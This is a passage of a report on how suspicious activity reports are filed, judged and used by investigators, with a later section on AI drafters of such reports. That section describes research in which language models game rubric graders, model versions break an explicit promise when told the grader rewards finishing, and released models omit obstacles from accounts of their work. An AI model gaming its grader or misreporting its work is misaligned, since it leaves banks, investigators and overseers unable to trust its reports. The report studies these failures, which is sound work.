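The outside rating is an assessment of the report rather than a record of what police later found, so a more persuasive narrative might earn a higher rating even if the suspicion is no better founded. The study also covers only the immediate response to an inspection. All four researchers worked for the Bank of Italy or its intelligence unit, the two bodies whose inspections they were evaluating.

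The main result is consistent with Takáts's theory, because Italian banks in 2012 may not have reached the point where heavier fines start to do harm. But the study contradicts the cruder claim that tougher supervision only ever produces more useless reports.

### When a weak report is worth filing

A second Italian study, *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022), had less favourable results. It used data from the intelligence unit for 2009 to 2012 to test whether a reform had cut false positives, as intended. Until the late 2000s, Italian banks identified suspicious transactions mainly by standard criteria from the law and the intelligence unit. The reform replaced this system with risk-based rules that required banks to use their own knowledge of each customer.

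In their model, a bank weighs all the evidence about a transaction and reports it if the total exceeds a threshold. Criminal transactions tend to produce more incriminating evidence than innocent ones, but the evidence for the two groups overlaps, so every threshold leads to some mistakes. The rows below return to the example of 10,000 transactions, of which 100 are criminal. The first row uses the earlier assumption that the bank judges 90% of each group correctly. In the second row, the bank has the same evidence but raises its threshold until it reports only 1% of innocent transactions.

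| Threshold | Criminal cases reported | Criminal cases missed | Innocent cases reported | Share of reports that concern a crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 90 | 10 | 990 | 8% |
| Higher | 59 | 41 | 99 | 37% |

The higher threshold cuts total mistakes from 1,000 to 140, and investigators would find the reports far more useful. But the bank misses four times as many criminals and deters fewer. In the model, a potential launderer compares the risk of being reported when guilty with the risk when innocent, and the higher threshold reduces that difference from 80 percentage points to 58.

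This model challenges how Takáts treats weak reports. It implies that filing them can be worthwhile if it deters enough crime, even though most concern innocent people. The two models differ because in Takáts's, too many reports weaken the government's investigations, whereas in this one, the expected punishment after a report does not shrink as reports increase. This model also gives banks a reason to avoid false positives, since reporting innocent customers can damage a bank's reputation.

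dalla Pellegrina and colleagues concluded that Italian banks had put deterrence ahead of accuracy and were "likely to 'cry wolf'". False positives probably increased after the reform, and missed cases decreased. The second finding is less secure than it sounds. Nobody observed the missed cases, and the researchers inferred the decrease from their model. They also assumed that the intelligence unit always judges reports correctly, which matters a great deal in a study of who was right.

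The two Italian studies seem to disagree, but they ask different questions. One compares inspected banks with uninspected ones under the same rules, and the other examines reporting after a change in the rules for everybody. Italian banks could have been filing many weak reports overall while an inspection left the mix about the same. In the inspection data, the intelligence unit gave a low rating to half of all reports, and the banks gave a low rating to only about a third. (dalla Pellegrina and colleagues describe the inspection study as showing an improvement in quality, which is more than its estimates support.)

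### Fewer and better reports in the Netherlands

The Netherlands is the usual example of a country that escaped defensive reporting. *How to Dodge Drowning in Data?* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) compared it with the United States after both countries had moved to risk-based rules. Excessive reporting decreased in the Netherlands and the quality of reports improved, while US banks simply filed more. As Gara and colleagues summarise the argument, Dutch supervisors relied on educating banks, whereas US authorities preferred harsh sanctions.

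The explanation is plausible and fits Takáts's advice to avoid excessive fines. However, a comparison of two countries cannot separate the effect of sanctions from the effects of other differences in their banks, laws and police.

In the example above, a bank that raises its threshold also files fewer but better reports. The share of reports about real crimes rises from 8% to 37%, but the number of missed criminals quadruples. Dutch banks may have learned to tell launderers from honest customers, which would reduce both kinds of mistake, or they may have stopped filing doubtful cases. Average quality would improve either way. A bank that judged an AI drafter by the quality of its filed reports would be equally unable to tell which had happened.

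### How far the European results apply to the United States

US banks already report much more than Italian banks did in 2012, when Italian banks filed 58,929 reports, about one for every 1,000 residents. US banks, savings associations and credit unions filed 2.193 million original reports in 2025, according to Forvis Mazars, more than six for every 1,000 residents. The years and legal definitions differ, so the comparison is rough. Still, if extra pressure eventually produces mostly weak reports, US banks are more likely to have reached that stage. In that case, the Italian result could be correct but misleading as a guide to the United States.

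The penalties differ as well. The Italian researchers grouped letters of reprimand with fines because they had too few cases to study each separately, so their 18% figure can't be used to estimate the effect of a very large fine. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN alone imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in three cases, including one against TD Bank.

A bank's size may also affect how it responds to an inspection. Italian banks with above-median transaction volumes added about eight reports a quarter after an inspection, compared with two at smaller banks. Larger banks already file more, so their percentage increase was not necessarily bigger. In the US, the largest filers submit such a large share of reports that national quality depends mostly on how they respond, which Italian averages can't predict.

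### U.S. Bank's missing alerts

The number and quality of filed reports do not reflect alerts that a bank never generates. In February 2018, FinCEN imposed a $185 million penalty on U.S. Bank, one of the country's largest banks. According to FinCEN's penalty assessment, the bank capped the number of alerts from its monitoring software instead of hiring enough staff to investigate them. Its anti-money-laundering staff warned managers about the risk.

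The bank also tested what it was missing because of the caps and found that it was failing to investigate and report thousands of suspicious transactions. It then ended the tests and kept the caps.

Federal prosecutors settled a parallel case with the bank at the same time. They faulted it for failing to report promptly on Scott Tucker, a customer who ran an illegal payday lending business and was convicted of racketeering in 2017.

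An orderly process can therefore miss a great deal of activity. Someone who checked only the investigated alerts could have found every file complete, because the suppressed alerts had no files. The case does not show that well-written closure notes hid any crimes, since the alerts were suppressed before anyone had a note to write. The bank discovered the problem only by looking at transactions its normal process had left out.

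## What happens to reports once investigators receive them

Investigators either read through new SARs looking for a case or search FinCEN's database for the name of someone they already suspect. A weak report about Marlow Flooring wastes the time of someone looking for new cases, but it could be very useful to someone already investigating the Portuguese exporter. This is one reason people disagree about how many reports are worthless.

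### Sorting new reports

The IRS's criminal investigation arm, IRS-CI, downloads thousands of SARs a month in its large districts. Its teams must quickly decide which ones to pursue, Maisha Horton told Adams & Reese. SAR review teams around the country assign each lead they choose to a suitable federal agency. According to the IRS, these teams seized assets worth $385.4 million between fiscal 2023 and 2025.

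The FBI sorts reports centrally. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) cites FBI officials as saying that the bureau analyses all Bank Secrecy Act reports (SARs, reports on large cash transactions, and a few other forms) electronically and distributes the results to its staff. An FBI agent may therefore follow up a lead without knowing that it came from a bank.

Too many reports can also make later reports worse. Officials at the UK's financial intelligence unit told GAO that they had moved staff from bank outreach to processing the volume of SARs, and that the quality of filings then fell. AI drafting could add to that volume. Jim Richards, the former Wells Fargo compliance head, predicted to Thomson Reuters that AI agents will lead to more SARs but not necessarily better ones. AUSTRAC has already warned about AI-generated reports.

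### Searching for a suspect

According to FinCEN, a few federal agencies ran 61.4 million of the 63.9 million searches in fiscal 2025 through their own systems, and the 464 agencies with access to FinCEN's search tool ran the other 2.5 million or so. Investigators typically search by name, date of birth or another identifier, and usually search every type of report at once.

Investigators also search the text of narratives, so Horton advises banks to repeat account numbers and other identifiers there, even if the form has separate fields for them. If an AI drafter mistypes an account number, investigators might be unable to find the report, however well the narrative reads.

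### A complete narrative and a useful one

IRS-CI wants the bank to show investigators where to begin, but does not expect it to solve the case. Horton recommends a timeline, an explanation of how the activity differs from the customer's stated business, and a brief note of what the bank considered before deciding to file. Banks should also save evidence that may soon disappear, such as branch video.

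Suppose Marlow's bank could file either of two complete narratives. Both cover all six elements, from who to how, and list the 22 deposits correctly. The first ends by calling the activity suspected money laundering. The second gives the exporter's account number and names two other tiling firms that pay the same exporter. It also includes the owner's explanation, which blamed a flood, and states that the bank found no news of one and that the branch has kept video of the deposits. An investigator who reads the second narrative knows whom to look at next and what to ask the bank for.

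An AI drafter can copy the account number from the bank's records, but finding the other two firms takes investigation. The links to those firms may also mean nothing, since a tiling business has ordinary reasons to buy tiles. If reviewers learn that investigators like connections between accounts, they may approve drafts that mention them, and the drafter may then include connections whether or not they matter. Horton's advice is sensible, but it is one experienced agent's view, and Horton offered no data on whether such narratives lead to more cases.

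Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective* (2013) raised this problem long before AI drafting. It argued that the usual tests of quality, such as whether a report is clearly written and covers the who, what, why and where, measure how well a bank crafts a credible narrative, not whether the report helped anyone. The article compared banks to a baseball player who learns at the end of the season only how many times he swung.

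### Where the 80 to 90% claim comes from

People in the industry often repeat that 80 to 90% of SARs have no operational value. The figure comes from *The Role of Financial Information-Sharing Partnerships in the Disruption of Crime*, a 2017 study by Maxwell and Artingstall for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. The study looked at the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia, Hong Kong and Singapore. It attributes the figure to interviews with past and present heads of financial intelligence units, in a sentence that Hardy quotes in full in *Suspicious Activity Reports Rarely Provide “Operational Value” to Law Enforcement Investigations*.

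These people ran the offices that receive the reports, so their opinion is worth having. But they gave estimates rather than counts, and they did not investigate the cases themselves. The figure also covers six countries with different reporting rules, so it is not an estimate for the United States.

"Operational value" in that sentence means value to active law enforcement investigations. A report about Marlow could lack this value because Marlow is innocent, because nobody has read the report, or because the investigation that will need it has not started. The claim therefore does not mean that 80 to 90% of reports are false positives.

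People dropped some of this when they repeated the claim. RUSI's summary presents the estimate as something the study "finds", and Hardy's title leaves out the word "active". Swift, which runs a messaging network for banks, published a version in which the reports have "no immediate value", which is fairer because it allows for value later.

More recent US figures can't settle the matter, because most are produced by working backwards from investigations to reports. *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026), a critique published by the Cato Institute, estimates that only about 275 IRS-CI investigations in fiscal 2025 originated in a Bank Secrecy Act report. The estimate assumes that IRS-CI opened about 2,631 investigations, the average for previous years. On that assumption, however, 275 is the number that began with a SAR, and the total for all types of report is about 308.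 Anthony also compares the 275 with 28.7 million reports, most of which are routine cash reports. A fairer comparison is with the 4.8 million SARs, which gives about one investigation for every 17,500 SARs.

That figure still looks bad, but it covers only one agency and leaves out every report that helped with an existing case, so it isn't the share of SARs that were useful. One investigation can also draw on many reports. Investigators reviewed 16,172 Bank Secrecy Act reports in the 37 cases that agencies nominated for FinCEN's 2025 awards, or about 437 per case. These were showpiece cases, so the usual number is probably much lower.

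The Dutch intelligence unit has made a more direct count, but it covers reports that businesses had to file whether or not they suspected anything, so we can infer little about SARs from it. Kellerman writes in *FinCEN and the Data Dilemma* that the unit received 1.9 million of these reports in 2019 under a single fixed indicator and found that only 686 related to suspicious activity. The authorities changed the indicator, and the number of reports fell sharply the next year.

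### Searched, used and started a case

IRS-CI publishes unusually detailed figures on its use of bank reports. The table combines its latest figures, from *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25*, with results from GAO's 2020 survey of six federal agencies.

| Measure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Searched | 94% of IRS-CI cases, fiscal 2025 | Someone checked the database, whether or not they found anything |
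| Linked to a SAR | 79.7% of investigations IRS-CI opened, fiscal 2025 | The main subject had at least one SAR, whether or not it helped |
| Used | 72% of investigators at six agencies, 2015–2018 | The investigator reported using some type of Bank Secrecy Act report |
| Started a case | About 10% of investigations IRS-CI opened, fiscal 2025 | The investigation originated in a SAR |

When a suspect is linked to a SAR, the investigation may even have prompted the report. A panellist quoted by Swift explained that banks sometimes report a customer after hearing from law enforcement or reading about a conviction in the press.

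The conviction rate doesn't show that the reports made a difference either. IRS-CI reports that 98% of its prosecutions involving subjects with a Bank Secrecy Act filing ended in conviction. But nearly nine in ten of the cases it recommended for prosecution had such a filing, so the 98% figure is close to the agency's conviction rate for all its cases.

GAO's survey comes closer to measuring actual use. GAO surveyed 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors, and about 57% replied. Of those who had started an investigation, 59% had used Bank Secrecy Act reports to do so, and 44% of those who had worked on prosecutions had used the reports in that work. The true figures could be higher, since a prosecutor may receive a suspect's bank statements without learning that a SAR led the investigator to them. They could also be lower if people who rely on the reports were more likely to reply.

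FinCEN's survey is much weaker evidence. In fiscal 2025, 90% of the roughly 1,400 users who responded said the data helped them identify new leads. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found that only 2% to 10% of users had answered earlier editions, and FinCEN now warns that low response rates may limit the usefulness of the results. An investigator can find a new lead in a case that is already open, so the 90% does not conflict with the small share of IRS-CI cases that start from a report, although Anthony argues that it does.

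FinCEN's figures for the FBI, like the IRS-CI figure of 79.7%, don't show whether the reports came before the investigations or contained anything agents didn't already know. In fiscal 2025, the share of active FBI investigations linked to SARs or cash reports ranged from 15.1% in international terrorism to 47.6% in the organised crime and drugs programme. FinCEN also counts 5,957 arrests, 4,727 indictments and 2,795 convictions of FBI suspects "tied to" Bank Secrecy Act reports that year.

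Of these measures, the share of cases that reports started is the best for judging whether banks bring unknown crimes to light, and also the least favorable to the reports. IRS-CI traced 13% of its investigations to Bank Secrecy Act reports of all types in fiscal 2020 and 2021, and 11.7% in 2025. The share may have fallen because the reports became less useful, or because IRS-CI found more cases by other means.

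### Why the Justice Department could not count results

When Congress asked for statistics on arrests and convictions linked to SARs, the Justice Department had no easy way to produce them. Suppose an agent reads the SAR on Marlow, subpoenas the firm's bank statements and uses them as evidence to win a conviction. The SAR is confidential, so it stays out of court filings. The department's case-tracking systems do not record where each piece of evidence came from, so nobody can later connect the conviction to the SAR.

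Officials also told GAO that one investigation may involve more than 100 reports, only some of them useful. No law or regulation defines what it means to "use" a report. Grand jury secrecy limits what agencies can record. The officials concluded that tracing reports to outcomes would be too expensive with their current systems.

These obstacles are serious, but GAO also found ordinary administrative failures. IRS-CI already tracked cases that began with suspicious activity reports, and the Secret Service knew it had used reports in 313 investigations in 2020 and 275 in 2021. The Justice Department's first report included neither agency's data. The department had emailed both agencies but received no reply, and it had no plan for following up. At IRS-CI, the person responsible for answering had left, while Secret Service officials knew of no request. GAO also rejected the idea that secrecy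 prevented better statistics, since the law protects individual reports, not totals.

The Organized Crime Drug Enforcement Task Forces, a body within the Justice Department, later began building a database to combine outcomes from several agencies, but the department shut the task forces down in 2025. GAO still lists its recommendation for government-wide figures as open.

IRS-CI has started to give banks feedback itself. In March 2025, it announced CI-FIRST (Feedback in Response to Strategic Threats), promising banks measurable results on how its investigators use SARs and advice on what to include in them (IRS-CI, 2025). Headquarters deals with the largest banks and local offices with smaller ones. By August, IRS-CI had held a CI-FIRST forum at its Washington headquarters, AML Intelligence (2025) reported.

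This could give a bank a much better signal than its own reviewers' approval. However, the IRS's February 2026 update describes the programme's aims but not how much feedback banks have received. IRS-CI can also give feedback only on its own cases, and it will find it easier to recognise the value of a report that started an investigation last year than of one that may help years from now.

### Reports that matter years later

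The best argument for keeping weak reports is that investigators may later link them with others. Suppose nobody reads the SAR on Marlow in 2026. Three years later, customs officers catch the Portuguese exporter sending crates of worthless tiles to the United States. An agent searches for the exporter's name and finds SARs on Marlow and four other firms, filed by five different banks. The agent can now see a network, although each report alone was too weak to justify an investigation.

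Some of the best evidence on how long reports stay useful concerns cash reports. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement had opened 5.7% of them in FinCEN's search portal within three years of filing and 6.6% within five. For the oldest reports, from fiscal 2014, the share was 7.6% after nine years. So investigators do go back to old reports, but they seem to open most of the ones they ever look at within the first few years.

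Investigators probably open a larger share of SARs than of cash reports, since most cash reports describe lawful activity. GAO found that law enforcement opened SARs about structuring, the offence Marlow's deposits suggest, more than 450,000 times a year between 2019 and 2022. Banks and other filers reported over 900,000 instances of structuring each year. These numbers don't show what share of SARs were opened, because one report can describe several instances and several people can open it.

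Whether a report was opened is also a poor measure of use. FinCEN's portal lets users download up to 5,000 reports at a time, and each counts as opened even if nobody reads it. An IRS-CI system records a report as opened when an agent loads a page that includes it among other information. Some use can also go uncounted, because an investigator can read the main details of a cash report on the search results screen without opening it.

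### Telling stored value from noise

The law that ordered the Justice Department's statistics in 2021 also required data on the time between a report's filing and its use. That figure would be very useful, but neither IRS-CI nor the Secret Service tracks it.

Tracking a sample would take less work than tracking every report. FinCEN could mark 10,000 SARs from one year, half of them strong and half weak, and follow them for ten years. Whenever investigators opened a marked report, they would record whether they learned anything new from it and whether they acted on it. Suppose 200 of the strong reports but only 10 of the weak ones helped someone in the first year. If another 150 weak reports helped over the next nine years, the weak reports had value that took time to appear, but if only five more did, they were mostly noise.

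A report can be useful and still add little to what the database already contains, so investigators would also need to say whether they could have found the same information elsewhere. GAO asked this about cash reports, and an estimated 64% of agencies said they could have used SARs instead with similar efficiency.

Banks report so many customers that some people named in SARs will turn up in later investigations by chance. To account for this, FinCEN could compare the subjects of weak SARs with similar customers who appear only in cash reports. It should count only investigations that began for a reason other than the SAR, such as a tip from an informant. Otherwise, the SAR might have caused the investigation, and the bank's suspicion would seem to predict crime when it had only drawn attention to the customer. If the two groups turned up equally often, the suspicion behind the weak SARs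 did not help predict who would be investigated.

The measure must also count the time investigators lose on useless matches. GAO found that law enforcement opened 52% of cash reports naming more than 50 people or firms in fiscal 2023, compared with 2.3% of all cash reports. Yet some officials said reports naming many parties are hard to interpret and often produce false matches. If a bank rewarded an AI drafter for how often investigators opened its reports, the drafter might therefore learn to name as many people as possible.

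## What happens when language models are trained to satisfy a grader

Developers can train a language model on scores from a grader, usually another language model that checks each answer against a list of criteria. In experiments from 2026, models trained this way improved at first, but many kept gaining points after they had stopped improving, and some ended up worse than they began. The experiments used medical and science questions, instruction-following and programming. Applying the results to suspicious activity reports is an inference, though a fairly natural one, because reviewers also judge narratives largely by what they include.

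### How a checklist becomes a reward

A rubric is a list of criteria against which a grader scores a text. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on rubrics in the usual way. For a SAR drafter, the procedure would go like this:

1. The developer collects cases and gives each one a rubric. Desirable features get positive weights and faults get negative ones.
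2. The model writes several drafts for the same case (16 in the study).
3. The grader decides, for each draft, whether each criterion holds.
4. A formula turns those decisions into a score between 0 and 1.
5. The training procedure compares each draft with the average for that case, then makes above-average kinds of draft more likely and below-average kinds less likely.

The score in step 4 is

R = [Σ w × g over desirable features + Σ |w| × (1 − g) over faults] / Σ |w|

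Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the grader finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. A draft earns points for each desirable feature the grader finds and each fault it does not find. If three features have a weight of 1 each and one fault has a weight of −1, a draft in which the grader finds two features and no fault scores (2 + 1)/4, or 0.75.

A bad draft can score well because the grader credits something the draft doesn't contain, or because the rubric leaves out something important. Since step 5 only compares drafts of the same case, training also reinforces a mediocre draft whenever the others score lower.

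### A complete narrative against a useful one

In this version of the Marlow case, the firm really is laundering money, and the bank has two drafts.

Draft A: "Marlow Flooring, a tiling contractor, made 22 cash deposits at four branches in May and June, each under $10,000. It wired most of the money to an exporter in Portugal within two days. This is out of pattern for the customer and indicates possible money laundering."

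Draft B: "Marlow Flooring, a tiling contractor, has taken in nearly five times the income it told us to expect. The owner says a flood brought in new customers, but we found no news of one. Two other tiling firms pay the same exporter, and all three gave us invoices with identical serial numbers."

| Criterion (one point each) | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Who: the customer and its business | Yes | Yes |
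| What: the instruments used | Yes | No |
| When: the period | Yes | No |
| Where: the branches and any foreign country | Yes | No |
| Why: how the activity differs from what the bank expected | Asserted, with no comparison | Yes |
| How: the method | Yes | No |
| Score from a lenient grader | 6/6 = 1.00 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Score from a strict grader | 5/6 = 0.83 | 2/6 = 0.33 |

Draft B gives an investigator an excellent lead, while draft A describes a pattern that a busy and honest tiler could also produce. Both graders still score draft A higher. The strict grader doesn't accept "out of pattern" as an explanation, but draft A loses only one point for it, so training with either grader would make drafts like A more likely. A narrative that combined both drafts would also score 6/6. The checklist therefore allows a good narrative, but it gives the model no extra points for finding the matching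 invoices.

A penalty can change the result. Suppose the bank adds one with a weight of −4 for drafts that allege a crime without addressing the customer's explanation. The strict grader now gives draft A 5/10 and draft B 6/10, so B wins, but this took a penalty equal to 40% of the total weight. The lenient grader gives both drafts 6/10. Either grader needs the case file to spot the fault, because draft A never mentions that the owner gave an explanation.

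### Weak and strong graders

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with 7 billion parameters, in four runs, two on medical questions and two on science questions, each with either a weak or a strong grader. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini (an old, cheap model) and the strong grader was GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which were not used in training, then checked the results. On the original model's medical answers, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and the strong grader on 92%.

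Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the grader credited but had not credited at the previous check. They then calculated the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

| Share of new credit that the panel rejected | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

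By the end of the medical run, about two-thirds of the new credit the weak grader gave was for criteria that the panel judged the answers had not met. That share may have risen partly because errors make up more of the new credit once real improvement slows. But the panel's scores, after rising from 0.25 to about 0.38, also slipped to 0.36 while the weak grader's scores kept climbing.

The same pattern appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper reports a quarter, which does not match its scores). The model trained with the strong grader reached 0.316 and stayed near that score.

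Using a bigger model did not solve the problem. When the researchers repeated the weak-grader medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rejected share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, although the bigger models earned higher scores from the panel.

The four runs produced 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In 36% of these cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In 35%, the grader credited something that the answer had only implied or had not properly supported, as the lenient grader did with "out of pattern" in draft A. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on roughly the right topic but did not make the required point. The strong grader made about a seventh as many of these mistakes as the weak one, with a similar split among the three types.

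On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel's members did, so the panel may have been wrong about some of the 15% to 28% it rejected under the strong grader. GPT-4o-mini matched the experts less well, which supports the comparison between the two graders.

### When the rubric leaves out what matters

A more accurate grader can't fix an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong grader to the original model. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it.

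| Average rating without the rubric (1 to 7) | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This likely happened because the rubrics mostly rewarded inclusion. Presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by including something, carried 90.2% of the weight, compared with 8.6% for absence-based criteria, which it meets by avoiding a fault. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

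Longer answers contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims overall. As answers to the same question met more presence-based criteria, they contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false did not rise. A model that pads a narrative with extra counterparties and transactions could likewise add errors without becoming less accurate per sentence.

The 78.4% figure should be treated with some caution. The instructions for judging without the rubric told the models to pay special attention to false claims, and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the original model's shorter answers. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the study's own questions. The researchers also did not retrain the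 model on rubrics with a different balance, so they could not show that the balance caused the decline.

The six elements of a SAR narrative (who, what, when, where, why and how) are all things to include. Completeness is valuable in a SAR, since an investigator may find a report only because it contains an account number. But a checklist made up entirely of such elements rewards inclusion even more than the medical rubrics did.

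A model may not need training to exploit such a checklist. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the original medical model's instructions, its score rose from 0.25 to 0.75, far higher than any trained model scored without seeing the rubric. Anyone can copy FinCEN's public checklist into a prompt, so a bank can learn very little from a high checklist score about which drafter investigates well.

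### When the honest answer is "we can't tell"

A bank often cannot establish whether a customer is a criminal, so a good rubric should allow a draft to say so. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether rubrics written by language models allow such admissions. They built tasks that ask for a firm conclusion when the evidence does not support one. For each task, one model wrote a rubric, a second wrote an answer designed to exploit it, and a third scored that answer against an honest one.

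One task asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence included no prevention trials, but one criterion in the rubric gave full credit for answering 0.0%, treating a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, that nobody could derive a probability from the evidence, scored 36.

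Across 150 tasks, an unsupported answer scored at least as high as the honest one in 8% to 26% of cases, depending on which of 11 models wrote the rubric. Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence helped only partly. On 45 especially hard tasks, the rate fell from 36% to 22% for the best of the three models given this instruction, and from 67% to 49% for the worst.

These rates depend heavily on which model decides whether an answer is unsupported. With the same rubrics and answers, three checking models gave rates of 33%, 67% and 76%. Qin and colleagues did not train any model on the rubrics, so they showed that the loophole exists but not that a model would learn to exploit it in training.

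A rubric for SARs could have the same loophole. If it awards points for a clear statement of why the activity is suspicious, a draft that calls Marlow's payments "consistent with trade-based laundering" may score higher than one that states the bank could not check the flood story. A rubric for closure notes could reward unjustified confidence that Marlow is innocent.

### Which of the grader's preferences a model exploits

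Researchers rarely know a grader's hidden preferences, so it is hard to tell what a model has exploited. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added the preferences themselves. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature. Because they recorded the score and the bonus separately, they could see when the model began to exploit the bonus.

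| Planted preference | Instruction-following | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Specific words | Hacking from step 116 | Hacking from step 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | No hacking | Hacking from step 68 |
| Praise of its own answer | Hacking from step 478 | Hacking from step 460 |
| A particular format | Hacking from step 301 | No hacking |

The model was quickest to exploit features that were already about as common in good answers as in poor ones. Early in training, the odds of self-praise in a good answer were only about half those in a poor one, so the ordinary score discouraged self-praise and the model took much longer to adopt it. The researchers suspect that the two runs without hacking involved features too rare for the model to find by chance, and that longer training might have changed the result, but they did not test this.

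The damage also varied with what the bonus rewarded. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, and ordinary training without a bonus raised this to 47.4. With a bonus for specific words, the model scored 44.4, so it kept some of the benefit of training. With a bonus for self-praise, it scored 36.1, well below the untrained model's score.

If reviewers like the phrase "rapid movement of funds", a drafter would probably learn to use it early, because the phrase also appears in many good narratives. If they like something that drafts rarely contain, that preference may never have a visible effect. A reviewer bias therefore won't necessarily corrupt the drafter, but the biases most likely to do so are also the hardest to notice.

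### Models that act on what they believe the grader wants

A model can pick up such habits without any notion of a grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for models that do have such a notion and change their behaviour to suit the grader. They used copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training.

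The researchers made two versions of each copy and trained them on invented documents. One version's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other version's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both versions a programming task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

The late copy of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier copy, the figures were 40% and 24%. Before it saw any documents, the late copy already broke its promise close to 87% of the time.

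Sensitivity to the grader also tended to increase during training across 14 programming tests, though unevenly. When the documents contrasted two other parties, such as users and developers, the model's responses changed much less during training. In a separate experiment, the researchers compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. The ordinary model shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version by 86.

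These results matter for SARs because a drafter might have a lot of information about its reviewers. It may read the bank's quality manual and corrections to earlier drafts. A drafter that behaved like the late copy of o3 would include Marlow's invoices if it predicted that reviewers would check for them, and might leave them out if it predicted that reviewers would prefer a clean story. It would then look honest wherever the bank was known to check. However, the percentages come from unfinished models without safety training, so they do not describe the o3 that people used. None of the tests involved financial crime.

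OpenAI has reported a different but possibly related problem in models it did release. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, the two models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.

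In a SAR, such an omission could be serious. A drafter that cannot open the Portuguese company register might write that it "found no adverse information about the exporter", which is true but misleading, and the reviewer would have no reason to repeat the search. A grader might like an account that presents the work as complete, but OpenAI's finding does not establish that training on a grader's scores caused the omissions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, considers Astra very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, but this is a commentator's opinion, not a measurement.

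OpenAI's remedy is at least easy to copy. A bank that uses such a model in its own software could instruct it to list every source it failed to reach, then compare that list with the software's log of failed searches.

### How far the results apply to SARs

The strongest reason to expect similar results for SARs is that a SAR reviewer sees the narrative but not the crime, much as a grader of medical answers sees the text but not the patient's recovery. Some drafting systems, such as Co-Investigator AI, also include an automatic judge, so the grader at a bank may itself be a language model. Human graders can be fooled too, since Wen and colleagues found that training a model on people's approval can make it better at misleading them.

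SARs should also be easier to check than medical answers, because ordinary software can compare all 22 deposits with the ledger and catch a wrong date however convincing the sentence sounds. A bank that runs this check before grading removes many of the errors a weak grader would miss. The remaining danger is a narrative that gives correct figures but selects facts misleadingly, which the medical experiments did not test directly.

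The amount of training matters too. Mahmoud and colleagues trained on each question five times, with 16 attempts each time, so their weak-grader figures probably overstate what would happen at a bank that only picks its favourite of a few prompts.

Model size is another uncertainty. The rubric-training experiments used models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, but banks can buy access to much more capable ones. A more capable model might investigate more thoroughly, or it might work out faster what the grader scores highly. The o3 results suggest the second, but they come from programming and honesty tests, not report writing.

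Finally, the experiments measured true quality mainly with other language models. If those models make the same mistakes as the grader, such as overrating fluent explanations, quality could have declined more than reported.

### What the remedies achieved

Using a stronger grader has the largest measured effect. In the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, overall quality judged without the rubric fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In the science runs, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak grader and 0.31 with the strong one. The strong grader is well worth its extra cost, but even in the science run that used it, the trained model beat the original only 37.6% of the time.

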